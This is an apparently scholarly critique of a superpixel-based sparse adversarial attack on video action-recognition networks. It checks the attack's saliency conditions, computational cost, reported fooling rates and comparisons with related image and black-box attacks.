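Summing also does little to limit how many frames change over the whole attack. Each round uses one frame, but the algorithm doesn't favour frames that earlier rounds have changed. It records which frames it has used but never reads that record. The key frame must be changing because the derivatives change. Du and colleagues say it changes automatically because the largest Sᵢ depends on n, but their formula for Sᵢ adds up every superpixel in the frame and does not contain n.

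### Three versions of the sign condition

According to the text, a useful superpixel has a positive derivative for the target and negative derivatives for the other classes. In the formula that Du and colleagues print, however, the derivatives for the other classes must also be greater than zero. The 2015 map has a third version, which looks only at the sum of the other classes' derivatives and requires that sum to be negative. In the toy example, each version selects a different superpixel:

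| Condition on the other classes | Frame 1 total | Frame 2 total | Superpixel selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every derivative negative (the text) | 17 | 12 | 1a |
| Sum of derivatives negative (the 2015 map) | 17 | 20 | 2a |
| Every derivative positive (the printed formula) | 0 | 9 | 2b |

The printed formula selects superpixel 2b, which is by far the worst choice. Each unit of brightening there raises B by 3 but also raises A, the true class, by 2, so B gains only 1 on A. It would gain 5 with superpixel 1a and 6 with 2a.

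If F stands for probabilities, the printed condition can't be met, because probabilities can't all rise at once. Every saliency score would be 0. If F stands for raw scores, the map would select superpixels that raise all the scores together, which is a poor way to change which one is highest. The ">" is most likely a misprint for "<".

Even with that correction, the rule in the text seems too strict for a real network. UCF101 has 101 classes, so 100 derivatives would have to be negative at once. Brightening superpixel 2c raises B by 7 relative to the true class, the largest gain in the table, but the superpixel fails the rule because C also rises slightly. It meets the 2015 condition, with a score of 2 × |−5 + 1| = 8. It seems more likely that the code follows the 2015 condition, but this is a guess.

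The printed score also differs from the 2015 one because it sums the absolute values of the other classes' derivatives, while the 2015 map sums the derivatives and then takes the absolute value. The results are the same when all of these derivatives are negative, but when the signs are mixed, the printed version counts a rise in a rival class as a benefit. For 2c it would give 2 × (5 + 1) = 12, which includes credit for raising C.

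### Why the attack mostly brightens pixels

The rule for changing a pixel p is

p ← p + η × sgn(∂F_g/∂p),

where sgn is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Du and colleagues state that this sign is the same as the sign of the superpixel's derivative. But a superpixel gets a score above zero only if its target derivative is positive, whichever version of the map is correct. The sign is then always +1, and the attack only brightens pixels.

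That leaves out some useful changes. In the toy example, darkening superpixel 1c would raise B by 2 while lowering A by 1 and C by 2. The 2015 attack covers such cases with a darkening map, but the video attack has no counterpart to it.

The sign would still matter if fewer than n superpixels in the key frame had scores above zero. The top n would then include some with a score of 0, whose target derivative could be negative. With n = 3, the toy attack would select all three superpixels in frame 1 and darken a pixel in 1c. This should be rare in a frame with 500 superpixels, unless the condition on the other classes is so strict that almost no superpixels meet it.

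The code may also compute the sign separately for each pixel, as the formula suggests. A superpixel with a positive derivative overall can contain pixels with negative ones, and the attack would then correctly darken those. But an attack that moves pixels in both directions can undo its own changes. Wiyatno and Xu record past directions in their maximal version to prevent this, but Du and colleagues describe no such safeguard.

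### Which pixels change, and in which video

Du and colleagues give two good reasons for changing only some pixels in a selected superpixel. Changing all of them would be more noticeable, and the pixels don't affect the output equally. But they don't explain how to choose the pixels. Their introduction mentions ranking them by contribution, which can't be done with the superpixel derivatives because all pixels in a superpixel share the same derivative. Ranking them would require each pixel's own derivative, which the superpixels were supposed to make unnecessary. The printed algorithm takes pixels 1 to n without defining their order.

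The total number of pixels changed per round is also unclear. The algorithm could change n pixels altogether or n in each of the n superpixels, so with n = 3 it could change either three pixels or nine.

The choice of pixels can determine whether a round helps. In the pair that Papernot and colleagues use as an example, one pixel slightly lowers the target's score and passes the test only because of its partner. A superpixel containing both would also pass, but if the attack then brightened only the first pixel, the target's score would fall. This can happen in the video attack because it scores about 25 pixels together and may change just one of them, whereas the 2015 attack changes every pixel that contributed to the score.

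It is also unclear which video the network receives. The printed algorithm first replaces the clip X with SLIC(X), then attacks that version and returns it. SLIC itself only assigns each pixel to a superpixel, so SLIC(X) would have to be something like a simplified clip, with each superpixel filled with its average colour. This would alter nearly every pixel before the attack began, and the network might misclassify the clip without any further change. That is hard to reconcile with results in which only a few hundred pixels change.

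The network therefore probably receives the original video, and SLIC only groups the pixels. The formulas leave this unclear, because the derivative in step 3 uses the simplified clip while the update rule uses the original. If the code also mixes them, it computes the derivatives for one video and applies the changes to another.

The notation also leaves out colour, which is a smaller gap. It has axes only for a video's frames, width and height, so changing a pixel could mean raising one colour value or all three.

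### Does the Jacobian really explode?

The main argument for superpixels is that they reduce computation. Du and colleagues write that computing the forward derivative for video leads to "dimension explosion", and that superpixels solve this by reducing the number of derivatives. They say the computation for this step is proportional to the number of superpixels. Whether that is right depends on how the attacker computes the Jacobian.

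Automatic differentiation, the usual way to compute derivatives in software, has two modes. Forward mode starts at one input and follows its effect through the network to every output. Reverse mode starts at one output and works back to every input. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, is a form of reverse mode. According to Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, computing the full Jacobian of a network with n inputs and m outputs takes n forward sweeps or m reverse sweeps. One forward sweep takes at most 2.5 times as much computation as running the network, and one reverse sweep takes at most 4 times as much.

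For the usual 16-frame clip and the 101 classes of UCF101, and assuming 500 superpixels per frame, or 8,000 in the clip, these limits give the following costs per round:

| Method | Sweeps | Cost, in runs of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward mode, every input value | 602,112 | up to about 1.5 million |
| Forward mode, every superpixel | 8,000 | up to 20,000 |
| Reverse mode, every input value | 101 | up to 404 |

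Computing a derivative for every pixel in forward mode does take a huge amount of computation, and superpixels reduce it by a factor of 75. But reverse mode takes about 50 times less computation than forward mode with superpixels, and it still gives a separate derivative for every pixel. The computation in reverse mode grows with the number of classes. Each run of the network also takes more computation on a longer or larger clip, and superpixels don't reduce this because the network still has to process every pixel.

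A small benchmark in *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) shows the same pattern. As the number of inputs to a physics formula rose from 8 to 50, computing its gradient in reverse mode continued to take about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself. The ratio rose from 2.7 to 7.7 in forward mode, and from 6.9 to 28.6 with numerical differences, which estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time.

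The 2015 attack may have encouraged the idea that more inputs mean more work. Papernot and colleagues derive the Jacobian by working forwards from each input, which is practical for digits with 784 pixels. But Du and colleagues say an attacker computes the forward derivative "via backpropagation". If their code does that, superpixels add work in this step, because the attacker would first get the derivatives of all the pixels and then sum them within each superpixel.

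Reverse mode needs extra memory because it has to keep the intermediate results of the forward run until the backward sweep has used them, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains. This can be a serious problem for video networks. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), computation grows with each extra output, in this case each class, but the memory for intermediate results stays the same. Superpixels don't reduce that memory.

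The 2015 condition would reduce the computation further because it needs only two derivatives per pixel, that of the target's score and that of the sum of all the other scores. A reverse sweep can start from any weighted sum of outputs, so two sweeps are enough for any number of classes. They take at most as much computation as 8 runs of the network, compared with 404 for the 101 sweeps needed by the rule in the text, which checks every class separately. This saving follows from how reverse mode works, and the video attack's description doesn't mention it.

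### The cost of searching the map

After computing the derivatives, the attacker must search for the best pixels, and in the 2015 attack this search took more computation than the derivatives did. Papernot and colleagues report that the most computationally demanding steps were the matrix operations that build the saliency map from the Jacobian. *Adversarial-Playground* (2017), which presents a tool for demonstrating attacks, likewise attributes most of the computation to choosing pixels with the map. Like Carlini and Wagner, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes it to the need to test every pair of pixels in every round.

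Most of the reduction in computation comes from dropping the pair search, which doesn't require superpixels. The video attack scores superpixels one at a time, and it could score single pixels in the same way. Ranking 600,000 numbers takes longer than ranking 8,000, but a modern computer can do it in a fraction of a second. Superpixels could help much more in a pair search, because the 602,112 values in the clip form about 181 billion pairs, while 8,000 superpixels form 32 million.

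SLIC made the white-box attack on LRCN 2.8 times faster on UCF101 and 3.9 times faster on HMDB51. If the time per round were proportional to the number of units, as Du and colleagues assume, using 500 superpixels per frame should have made the derivative step about 25 times faster at 112 by 112 pixels. The observed speedup may have come from fewer rounds or from code that processed the smaller map more efficiently, but the total times aren't enough to tell which. Running SLIC adds little time. At the speed Achanta and colleagues measured in 2011, segmenting the whole clip would take about a second, and the white-box attack does it only once.

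Superpixels save much more computation when the attacker can't backpropagate. Margossian notes that numerical differences require at least one run of the function for every derivative, so the attacker would need at least 602,112 runs for all the values in the clip, compared with at least 8,000 for the superpixels. The black-box version of the attack has a similar problem because it has to estimate derivatives from the network's outputs, and Du and colleagues warn that these estimates become less accurate as the number of derivatives grows.

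## What the superpixel attack achieved with full access to the model

Du and colleagues tested the superpixel attack with full access to two networks, C3D and LRCN, using videos from UCF101 and HMDB51. The attack fooled the network on every test video in three of the four experiments, and on 96% of them in the fourth. It changed between about 170 and 800 pixels per clip on average.

### How Du and colleagues chose the settings

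They tuned the attack only on C3D with UCF101, fixing each setting before varying the next. The fooling rate levelled off at around 800 rounds, so they set the limit at 800. The number of superpixels per round, n, hardly affected the fooling rate, but other measures worsened sharply above n = 3. They chose the step size (3% of the brightness range) and the number of superpixels (500) in the same way, by looking for a bend in the curve. They say n = 5 is better when time matters most.

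Tuning one setting at a time can miss how the settings interact. Du and colleagues chose the 800-round limit while the step was still 10% of the brightness range, which takes a pixel from black to white in 10 rounds. With the later 3% step, the same change takes 34 rounds, so the 800-round limit allowed much less change.

The other experiments used the same settings, except with 1,000 superpixels for HMDB51. Any difference in results between the two datasets may therefore come partly from the size of the superpixels. C3D on HMDB51 was the hardest case, and it might have needed more rounds than the limit allowed, since that limit was chosen on an easier dataset.

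Du and colleagues don't give the number of videos they attacked. A rate of 96% could mean 24 out of 25 or 96 out of 100, and a perfect score is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If the attack succeeds on all of 25 videos, the true fooling rate could still be as low as 89% (at 95% confidence), compared with 97% if it succeeds on all of 100.

### The four results

| Network and dataset | Accuracy before attack | Fooling rate | Pixels changed | Time per video |
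|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 85.88% | 100% | 211.5 | 29.5 s |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 59.57% | 96% | 800.2 | 123.8 s |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 64.92% | 100% | 187.4 | 26.8 s |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 37.24% | 100% | 170.8 | 32.5 s |

The attack starts only from correctly classified videos, so if the sample was representative, it would cut C3D's accuracy on HMDB51 from 59.57% to about 2.4% and the other three accuracies to roughly zero. Du and colleagues also describe a targeted version but give no separate success rate for it.

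The attack takes longer when it changes more pixels. It took 0.14 or 0.15 seconds per changed pixel in the first three experiments and 0.19 seconds in the last. Attacking C3D took about four times as long on HMDB51 as on UCF101, mostly because the attack changed almost four times as many pixels.

It isn't clear why that case was so much harder. Du and colleagues suppose that C3D learned more robust features from HMDB51, but they don't test this, and for LRCN the same dataset needed the fewest changed pixels. The average may also be misleading, and they don't report the median, which would show whether it is. They don't say whether the average includes failed attacks, which run for all 800 rounds and can keep adding pixels. If the sample was 25 videos, one failure with about 15,000 changed pixels would raise an average of 211.5 to 800.

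### How many frames the attack touched

Du and colleagues report temporal sparsity as a percentage, which hides how many frames the attack changed:

| Network and dataset | Temporal sparsity | Frames changed, out of 16 | Changed pixels per changed frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 25% | 12 | 18 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 12.5% | 14 | 57 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 37.5% | 10 | 19 |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 50% | 8 | 21 |

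The pictures in the paper show changes to far fewer frames than these numbers do. In one white-box example, changing a single frame makes the network label a "TaiChi" video "GolfSwing", and in another picture, one altered frame accompanies a change from "BlowDryHair" to "BandMarching". Du and colleagues also criticise earlier sparse attacks for perturbing nearly half of the frames, yet by their own figures their attack perturbs at least half in every experiment.

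One possible innocent explanation is that the column gives the worst case in each experiment. If so, single-frame successes could be common. All four percentages are exact multiples of 1/16, which would be unlikely if they were averages over many videos, and the value for C3D in the black-box results is the lowest that the settings allow. But Du and colleagues define the measure for one video and don't say how they combined results across videos, so this explanation is a guess.

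If the figures do describe typical attacks, the key-frame step isn't limiting the changes to a few frames. Du and colleagues introduced it because picking the best superpixels from the whole clip might spread the changes over all the frames, and changing 14 of 16 frames is close to that. They didn't run the attack without the key-frame step, so its benefit is unknown.

### Checking the pixel counts and the MAP

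The spatial sparsities for LRCN imply two different clip sizes, about 175,000 and 142,000 pixels. Rounding can't explain the difference, since it could shift either figure by less than 1%. With 16 frames per clip, the frames would measure roughly 105 by 105 and 94 by 94 pixels. Neither matches the usual 112 by 112 input of C3D or the 299 by 299 pixels that LRCN's Inception V3 normally takes. The two sizes don't seem to come from mixing two runs, because the same times are listed beside the sparsities and the pixel counts.

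Du and colleagues' main claim, that the attack changes fewer than 1% of the pixels, still holds. Even in the worst result, the attack changed 800.2 pixels, or 0.56% of the smaller clip size.

The MAP values are a bigger problem, and not only the impossibly high 2.67 for C3D on UCF101. The average change per changed pixel is the reported MAP multiplied by the size of a 16-frame clip at 112 by 112 pixels, then divided by the number of changed pixels. This average can be at most 255 levels, or 765 if the three colours are added together.

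| Network and dataset | Reported MAP | Implied change per pixel | If MAP is 10 times too large | If MAP is 16 times too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 2.67 | 2,534 | 253 | 158 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 9.76 | 2,448 | 245 | 153 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 1.23 | 1,317 | 132 | 82 |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 1.70 | 1,998 | 200 | 125 |

Taken at face value, all four are impossible at this frame size. The error could have happened in at least two ways. Du and colleagues multiply MAP by ten in their plots of the settings so that all the curves fit on one axis, and they may have done the same in the results. The average changes would then be possible, but 253 levels out of 255 is believable only if it is the sum of the three colours, or about 84 levels per colour. Alternatively, they may have divided by the number of pixels in one frame instead of all 16. That looks like the mistake in the MAP values that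 Haghjooei and Rezghi report for V-BAD, and it gives plausible changes without adding up the colours. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right, if either is.

Comparisons within the column are safer. On UCF101, the attack on LRCN altered each changed pixel about half as much as the attack on C3D did, provided both networks received frames of the same size.

### The comparison with the l2,1 attack

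Du and colleagues compare their attack with the l2,1 attack of Wei and colleagues, on LRCN only.

| Dataset and attack | Fooling rate | Frames left clean | Pixels left clean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, l2,1 | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 28.32 s |
| UCF101, superpixel | 100% | 37.5% | 99.893% | 26.8 s |
| HMDB51, l2,1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 33.7 s |
| HMDB51, superpixel | 100% | 50% | 99.880% | 32.5 s |

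Going by these percentages, the l2,1 attack changes about 580 times as many pixels on UCF101 and 420 times as many on HMDB51. This difference is real but unsurprising, because the l2,1 norm penalises changes in extra frames but doesn't discourage changing more pixels within a frame that the attack has already changed. A sparse image attack adapted to video, such as SparseFool, would have been a harder test. The comparison also leaves out MAP, so it doesn't show how much each attack altered the pixels it changed.

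The temporal sparsities are probably identical because of how the comparison was set up. Wei and colleagues' method lets the attacker choose in advance which frames to perturb, so Du and colleagues may have allowed it as many frames as their own attack used. The method can work with a smaller share of frames than 10 out of 16, since Wei and colleagues fooled a similar kind of network on all their UCF101 test videos by perturbing 8 frames out of 40.

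The superpixel attack took 1.5 seconds (5%) less on UCF101 and 1.2 seconds (4%) less on HMDB51. Du and colleagues report only average times, not how much they vary between videos. A gap this small could easily disappear with a different stopping rule or better code, so it's better to treat the two attacks as equally fast.

### What happens without superpixels

Du and colleagues also ran the attack on LRCN without SLIC. The fooling rate stayed at 100% and the temporal sparsity didn't change, but the other two measures moved in opposite directions:

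| Dataset | Time with SLIC | Time without | Pixels changed with SLIC | Pixels changed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 26.8 s | 74.6 s | 0.107% | 0.023% |
| HMDB51 | 32.5 s | 127.6 s | 0.120% | 0.021% |

Superpixels made the attack about three to four times faster, but they also made it change about five times as many pixels. The version without superpixels was the sparsest attack in the paper. It changed roughly 40 pixels per clip on UCF101 and 30 on HMDB51, or about four in each changed frame, as estimated by scaling down the earlier counts of 187.4 and 170.8.

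The attack may lose sparsity because the pixels in a superpixel share a derivative, so the derivative can't be used to tell which of them matter. The attack would then waste some of its changes on pixels with little effect and have to make more changes elsewhere. This is more likely than Du and colleagues' explanation, which is that the attack perturbs the pixels in a superpixel together because they share a derivative. They describe the attack as changing only n pixels from the selected superpixels.

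The test also shows that the superpixel attack's small lead in speed over the l2,1 attack came from SLIC. Without SLIC, it would have been 2.6 times slower than the l2,1 attack on UCF101 and 3.8 times slower on HMDB51. For someone testing a network they have full access to, an extra minute or so per video may be acceptable if the attack changes a fifth as many pixels. Efficient use of backpropagation may even remove the need to choose between speed and changing fewer pixels.

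They also didn't compare the saliency map with simpler ways of choosing pixels, such as taking those with the largest loss gradient or picking them at random. Their results show that a few hundred pixels are enough to fool these networks, but it's still unclear how much of that success depends on the Jacobian ranking.

### Superpixels in an image attack that isn't sparse

An attack on still images uses superpixels for a different purpose. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, work in the black-box setting, using the network's scores. Their attack changes essentially every pixel, but by no more than 4 levels out of 255. It only has to decide, for each colour value, whether to go up or down:

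1. Raise every colour value in the image by the full amount.
2. Pick an area, reverse the direction of the change there, and submit the image to the network.
3. Keep the reversal if it narrows or overturns the true class's lead over the best wrong class. Otherwise undo it.
4. After trying every area, divide the image into about four times as many superpixels and continue. Each area is one superpixel in one colour channel.

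Earlier attacks of this kind used square or other rectangular areas. Oe and colleagues first checked whether the shape matters by running the same search with different values for the weight that SLIC gives to position. At one extreme, SLIC produces plain squares. The attack worked best with compact areas with little variation in colour, and ordinary superpixels combine the two well.

They then tested the attack on 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, with 5,000 images each. After 1,000 rounds, it produced the highest error rate on all 19 networks, on average 2.10 percentage points above the best of four earlier attacks. After 100 rounds, the average lead was 1.65 points, but on the one standard ResNet-50 it did worse than SignHunter, an earlier attack (47.52% against 50.08%). These error rates include images that the networks misclassified before the attack, so they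 aren't comparable with the fooling rates on video.

The gain is small but consistent. Some of it may come from the new search procedure rather than the shape of the areas, since the attack differs from those it was compared with in both. The black-box version of the video attack had already used superpixels in 2022, though Oe and colleagues write that they know of no black-box attack before theirs that did.

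Both attacks use superpixels to narrow the search, not to reduce the number of changed pixels. This isn't a problem for Oe and colleagues, whose attack isn't meant to be sparse, but it works against the video attack's main goal of sparsity.

### Image attacks that group pixels for structure

Other image attacks are sparse in groups, meaning they are designed to change few regions, though not necessarily few pixels. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced group sparsity to adversarial attacks. It divides the image into small square patches and penalises the l2,1 norm of the change, grouped by patch instead of by frame.

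Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, use overlapping square windows instead. Their attack, ATOS, adds up one penalty per window:

penalty = Σ (1 − exp(−s/(2σ²))),

where s is the sum of the squared changes inside the window and σ is a constant that shrinks during the attack. An untouched window adds 0. As σ shrinks, any window with a change in it adds nearly 1, so the total approaches the number of windows touched. Suppose the windows measure 4 by 4 pixels and slide one pixel at a time, the setting for small images. A pixel away from the border then lies in 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels touches 32 windows, but changing two neighbours touches only 20, so the penalty draws the changes together.

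Both Heshmati and colleagues and Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, report results for the same basic method with and without larger groups. In every case the grouped version changes more of the image, and the video attack fits the same pattern:

| Attack and test | Unit | Without grouping | With grouping | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
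| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | colour values | 165 | 502 | 3.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ImageNet | colour values | 2,706 | 7,711 | 2.8 |
| ATOS, CIFAR-10 | pixels | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| ATOS, ImageNet, ResNet152 | pixels | 98 | 666 | 6.8 |
| ATOS, ImageNet, ViT-s16 | pixels | 211 | 860 | 4.1 |
| Du and colleagues, LRCN, UCF101 | share of pixels | 0.023% | 0.107% | 4.7 |
| Du and colleagues, LRCN, HMDB51 | share of pixels | 0.021% | 0.120% | 5.7 |

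All the image attacks in the table succeeded on every image. The figures for Zhu and colleagues are averages over targeted attacks, while those for ATOS are for untargeted attacks. The ratios are more useful than the counts because the counts come from different networks and different limits on the size of each change.

The increase has different causes in the image and video attacks. The image attacks are penalized for changing a region at all, so once they do, little discourages changes to its other pixels. The video attack changes only some of the pixels in each superpixel, but it doesn't identify which ones are best to change.

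The image attacks change extra pixels by design, to give the perturbations structure. Xu and colleagues wanted perturbations that are easier to interpret. They compared the changed areas with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on for a given class. On 500 ImageNet examples, their attack scored 0.77 for overlap with these maps, compared with 0.65 for a dense attack by Carlini and Wagner. Zhu and colleagues found that their ungrouped changes sometimes fell outside the object, at pixels that happened to help the attack, while the grouped changes generally covered the parts that identify the object.

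This is a further reason to doubt that the positions changed by the video attack show what matters to the classifier. The attack changes around 20 scattered pixels in a frame, so it resembles the ungrouped version much more than the grouped one. The evidence for grouped attacks also has a weakness, because their penalties favor compact regions and a compact result therefore doesn't by itself reveal anything about the network.

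An attack can change fewer pixels than another but spread them over more regions. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) reports another grouped attack that improves group sparsity by 50.9% on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% on ImageNet, with a 100% success rate. When Heshmati and colleagues tested it, it succeeded on 98.4% to 100% of images. In their untargeted test on the ViT-s16 network, it changed fewer pixels than ATOS (374 compared with 860) but touched more small windows (1,107 compared with 860).

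The result also depends on whether the attack minimises colour values or pixels. On ResNet152, the version of ATOS that minimises colour values changed 141 values in 131 pixels, while the version that minimises pixels changed 256 values in 98 pixels. Limiting the size of the changes has a much larger effect. When Heshmati and colleagues added a penalty that kept the largest change to about 2% of the brightness range, the pixel version needed 739 pixels instead of 98. The video attack's low pixel counts are partly due to having no such limit, since its pixels can go up to the brightest value in the frame.

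Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, let the attacker choose the shape of the groups, such as a row, a column or a patch. Their method marks the positions of the groups in one array, then stamps a small template of the shape at each position to get the set of pixels that may change. The attack then only has to optimise the positions and the new colours. They motivate this with physical examples such as stickers on road signs and broken pixels in LED screens. Du and colleagues conclude that their own attack can't carry over to the physical world because sparse changes are too hard to place there. That may be true of 200 separate pixels scattered over a dozen frames, but a sticker is also a sparse change whose pixels stay together.

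## The superpixel attack when only the model's scores are visible

An attacker who sees only a network's class scores can't compute the Jacobian by backpropagation. In the black-box version of their attack, Du and colleagues estimate the derivatives by making small random changes to the video and recording how the scores respond. This version fooled the networks on 84% to 96% of videos. It needed roughly 15,000 to 53,000 queries per video and always changed more pixels than the white-box version.

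### Estimating a gradient from scores

The estimates come from natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, adapted for attacks on image classifiers. Let x be the input and F the score to raise. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector δ, with one number from a standard Gaussian distribution for each unknown derivative.
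2. Submit two inputs, x + σδ and x − σδ, where σ is a small constant.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, and multiply δ by the difference.
4. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.

With n pairs, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) × Σᵢ [F(x + σδᵢ) − F(x − σδᵢ)] δᵢ.

Each pair measures how steeply the score rises or falls along one random direction. An estimate from a single pair attributes some of the change to the wrong inputs, but these errors cancel out over many pairs.

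Suppose there are two superpixels whose true derivatives are 2 and −1, the current score is 5, and σ is 0.1. Two pairs could give these results:

| Pair | δ | Score at x + σδ | Score at x − σδ | Difference / 2σ | Multiplied by δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 5.15 | 4.85 | 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 1.5) | 4.75 | 5.25 | −2.5 | (1.25, −3.75) |
| **Average** | | | | | **(1.375, −1.5)** |

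After four queries, both signs are right but the sizes are wrong. The first pair of queries alone would have given the second superpixel the wrong sign.

Pairing the queries removes a large source of noise. An estimate from the first query alone would be 5.15/0.1 × (1, 0.5) = (51.5, 25.75), which mostly reflects the starting score of 5. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) note in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that single-query estimates are rarely used because they vary so much. They add that a smaller σ brings the estimate closer to the true gradient, but if σ is too small, noise in the system can hide the difference between the two scores. Du and colleagues don't give the value of σ they used.

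### Why superpixels have a clearer purpose here

Each pair of queries gives one measurement per class score, however many derivatives the attacker wants to know. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, derive the resulting error for small Gaussian changes:

expected ‖ĝ − g‖² = ((m + 1)/n) × ‖g‖²,

where g is the true gradient, m is the number of unknowns and n is the number of random directions. They study network training and use one unchanged input as a baseline instead of pairs, but a pair measures the same slope, so the formula applies with n counting pairs. Making σ smaller doesn't remove this error.

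The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the gradient estimate's expected squared error down to the squared length of the gradient. An estimate with that much error is still poor. The counts are for the usual 112 by 112 frames with 500 superpixels each.

| What the attacker estimates | Unknowns | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value in the clip | 602,112 | 1,204,226 |
| Every colour value in one frame | 37,632 | 75,266 |
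| Every superpixel in the clip | 8,000 | 16,002 |
| Every superpixel in one frame | 500 | 1,002 |

When only the model's scores are visible, every extra unknown makes the estimate worse or the attack longer, which is not the case with backpropagation. Choosing one frame and then dividing it into superpixels reduces the number of unknowns by a factor of about 1,200.

Grouping pixels only helps if their derivatives are similar. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested whether this holds for nearby pixels by replacing the gradient within each square tile with its average, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The averaged gradient still pointed in roughly the same direction as the original, even with large tiles. Superpixels follow the colours in the frame, so the derivatives within a superpixel may be more similar than those within a square, though Du and colleagues don't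 compare the two.

Liu and colleagues point out that once the number of queries reaches the number of unknowns, an attacker can get a more accurate estimate than NES gives by changing one input at a time. With 500 unknowns, that would take 501 queries for one frame, half as many as the very rough NES estimate in the table. NES therefore makes sense only if the attack can work with far worse estimates than the one in the table.

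Dense attacks can succeed with rough gradient estimates. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct direction for a random 20% of the colour values and random directions for the rest, and the network still misclassified more than 60% of the images. That attack changes every value, so the many small errors partly cancel. The superpixel attack instead uses only its few highest-ranked estimates, which may rank highly because their errors are large.

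### The black-box algorithm

The attack first picks a target label g in the same way as the white-box version, then does the following:

1. Black out every frame except one, submit the clip and record the score for g. Do this for each of the 16 frames.
2. Make the frame with the highest score the key frame.
3. Run SLIC on that frame only.
4. Use NES to estimate how each superpixel in the frame affects each class score. The same queries serve all the classes, because each answer contains every score.
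5. Compute the saliency map, take the n best superpixels and change n pixels inside them by the usual 3% step.
6. Repeat until the network outputs g or the attack reaches 5,000 rounds. After every 600 rounds, switch to another frame and double n.

The switch is necessary because the changes are too small to alter which frame scores highest. Without the switch, the attack would keep changing the same frame, moving on to less and less useful pixels.

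The frame score identifies the frame that already looks most like the target class when shown alone. This may not be the same frame that the white-box map is used to find, which is the one where changes would have the largest effect. Scoring frames alone also seems better suited to LRCN than to C3D, because C3D mixes neighbouring frames and here receives one frame surrounded by black frames.

As in the white-box case, the printed algorithm doesn't quite match the text. Its loop for scoring frames runs over the number of classes instead of the number of frames. It also never blacks a frame out again after showing it, so each score would cover every frame shown so far. To switch frames, it sets the old frame's score to zero, but the next round recalculates all the scores and could pick the same frame again. The working code presumably avoids these problems.

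The number of random samples per estimate is less certain, because Du and colleagues call it T, the letter they also use for the number of frames. If both are 16, each estimate uses eight pairs, and its expected squared error is 501/8, or about 63, times the squared length of the gradient. For a typical superpixel, the error would then be about eight times as large as the derivative, and ranking superpixels by these estimates would be only slightly better than ranking them at random.

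### Results on C3D and LRCN

| Network and dataset | Fooling rate | Frames changed, out of 16 | Pixels changed | Pixels changed with full access | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 88% | 9 | 3,830.4 | 211.5 | 41,585 |
| C3D, HMDB51 | 84% | 9 | 5,940.3 | 800.2 | 52,607 |
| LRCN, UCF101 | 84% | 3 | 437.3 | 187.4 | 19,677 |
| LRCN, HMDB51 | 95.9% | 3 | 263.8 | 170.8 | 14,776 |

C3D was harder to attack than LRCN on every measure except the fooling rate on UCF101. On C3D with UCF101, the attack changed 18 times as many pixels as the white-box version did, but on LRCN with HMDB51 it changed only 1.5 times as many.

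Du and colleagues' headline claim, that the attack changes fewer than 1% of the pixels, probably fails for C3D. At the usual input size, 3,830 pixels are 1.9% of the clip and 5,940 are 3.0%. They report black-box spatial sparsity only for LRCN, where the claim holds. (Those percentages again imply different clip sizes for the same network, about 312,000 pixels on UCF101 and 165,000 on HMDB51.)

They attribute the extra pixels to inaccurate derivatives. The doubling of n, which starts at 3, may matter as much. By the ninth frame n would reach 768, more than the 500 superpixels in a UCF101 frame, so an attack that runs that long is hardly selective about which pixels it changes.

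The frame counts for C3D are also questionable. They correspond to a temporal sparsity of 43.75%, the lowest value the settings allow, because an attack that runs for 5,000 rounds and switches frames every 600 can use at most nine frames. If 43.75% is an average, every run used all nine. But the attack only reaches the ninth frame after round 4,800, so every successful attack would have succeeded in the last 200 rounds, which is hard to believe. The query counts don't fit either. An average of 41,585 queries over at least 4,800 rounds is at most 8.7 per round, but the algorithm scores the frames in every round, which alone takes 16 queries.

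As with the white-box figures, the column more likely gives the worst case, here among the successful attacks. This also fits the LRCN result, since the reported sparsity of 81.25% corresponds to three frames, while the failed runs should have reached nine. In one pictured example, changing two frames changed the predicted label from "HulaHoop" to "JumpingJack".

### The comparison with V-BAD

Du and colleagues compare their attack on LRCN with V-BAD, a dense attack that also uses NES, but on patches of each frame.

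| Dataset and attack | Fooling rate | Frames left clean | Pixels left clean | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, V-BAD | 76% | 0% | 0% | 40,265 |
| UCF101, superpixel | 96% | 81.25% | 99.860% | 19,677 |
| HMDB51, V-BAD | 90% | 0% | 0% | 24,120 |
| HMDB51, superpixel | 96% | 81.25% | 99.840% | 14,776 |

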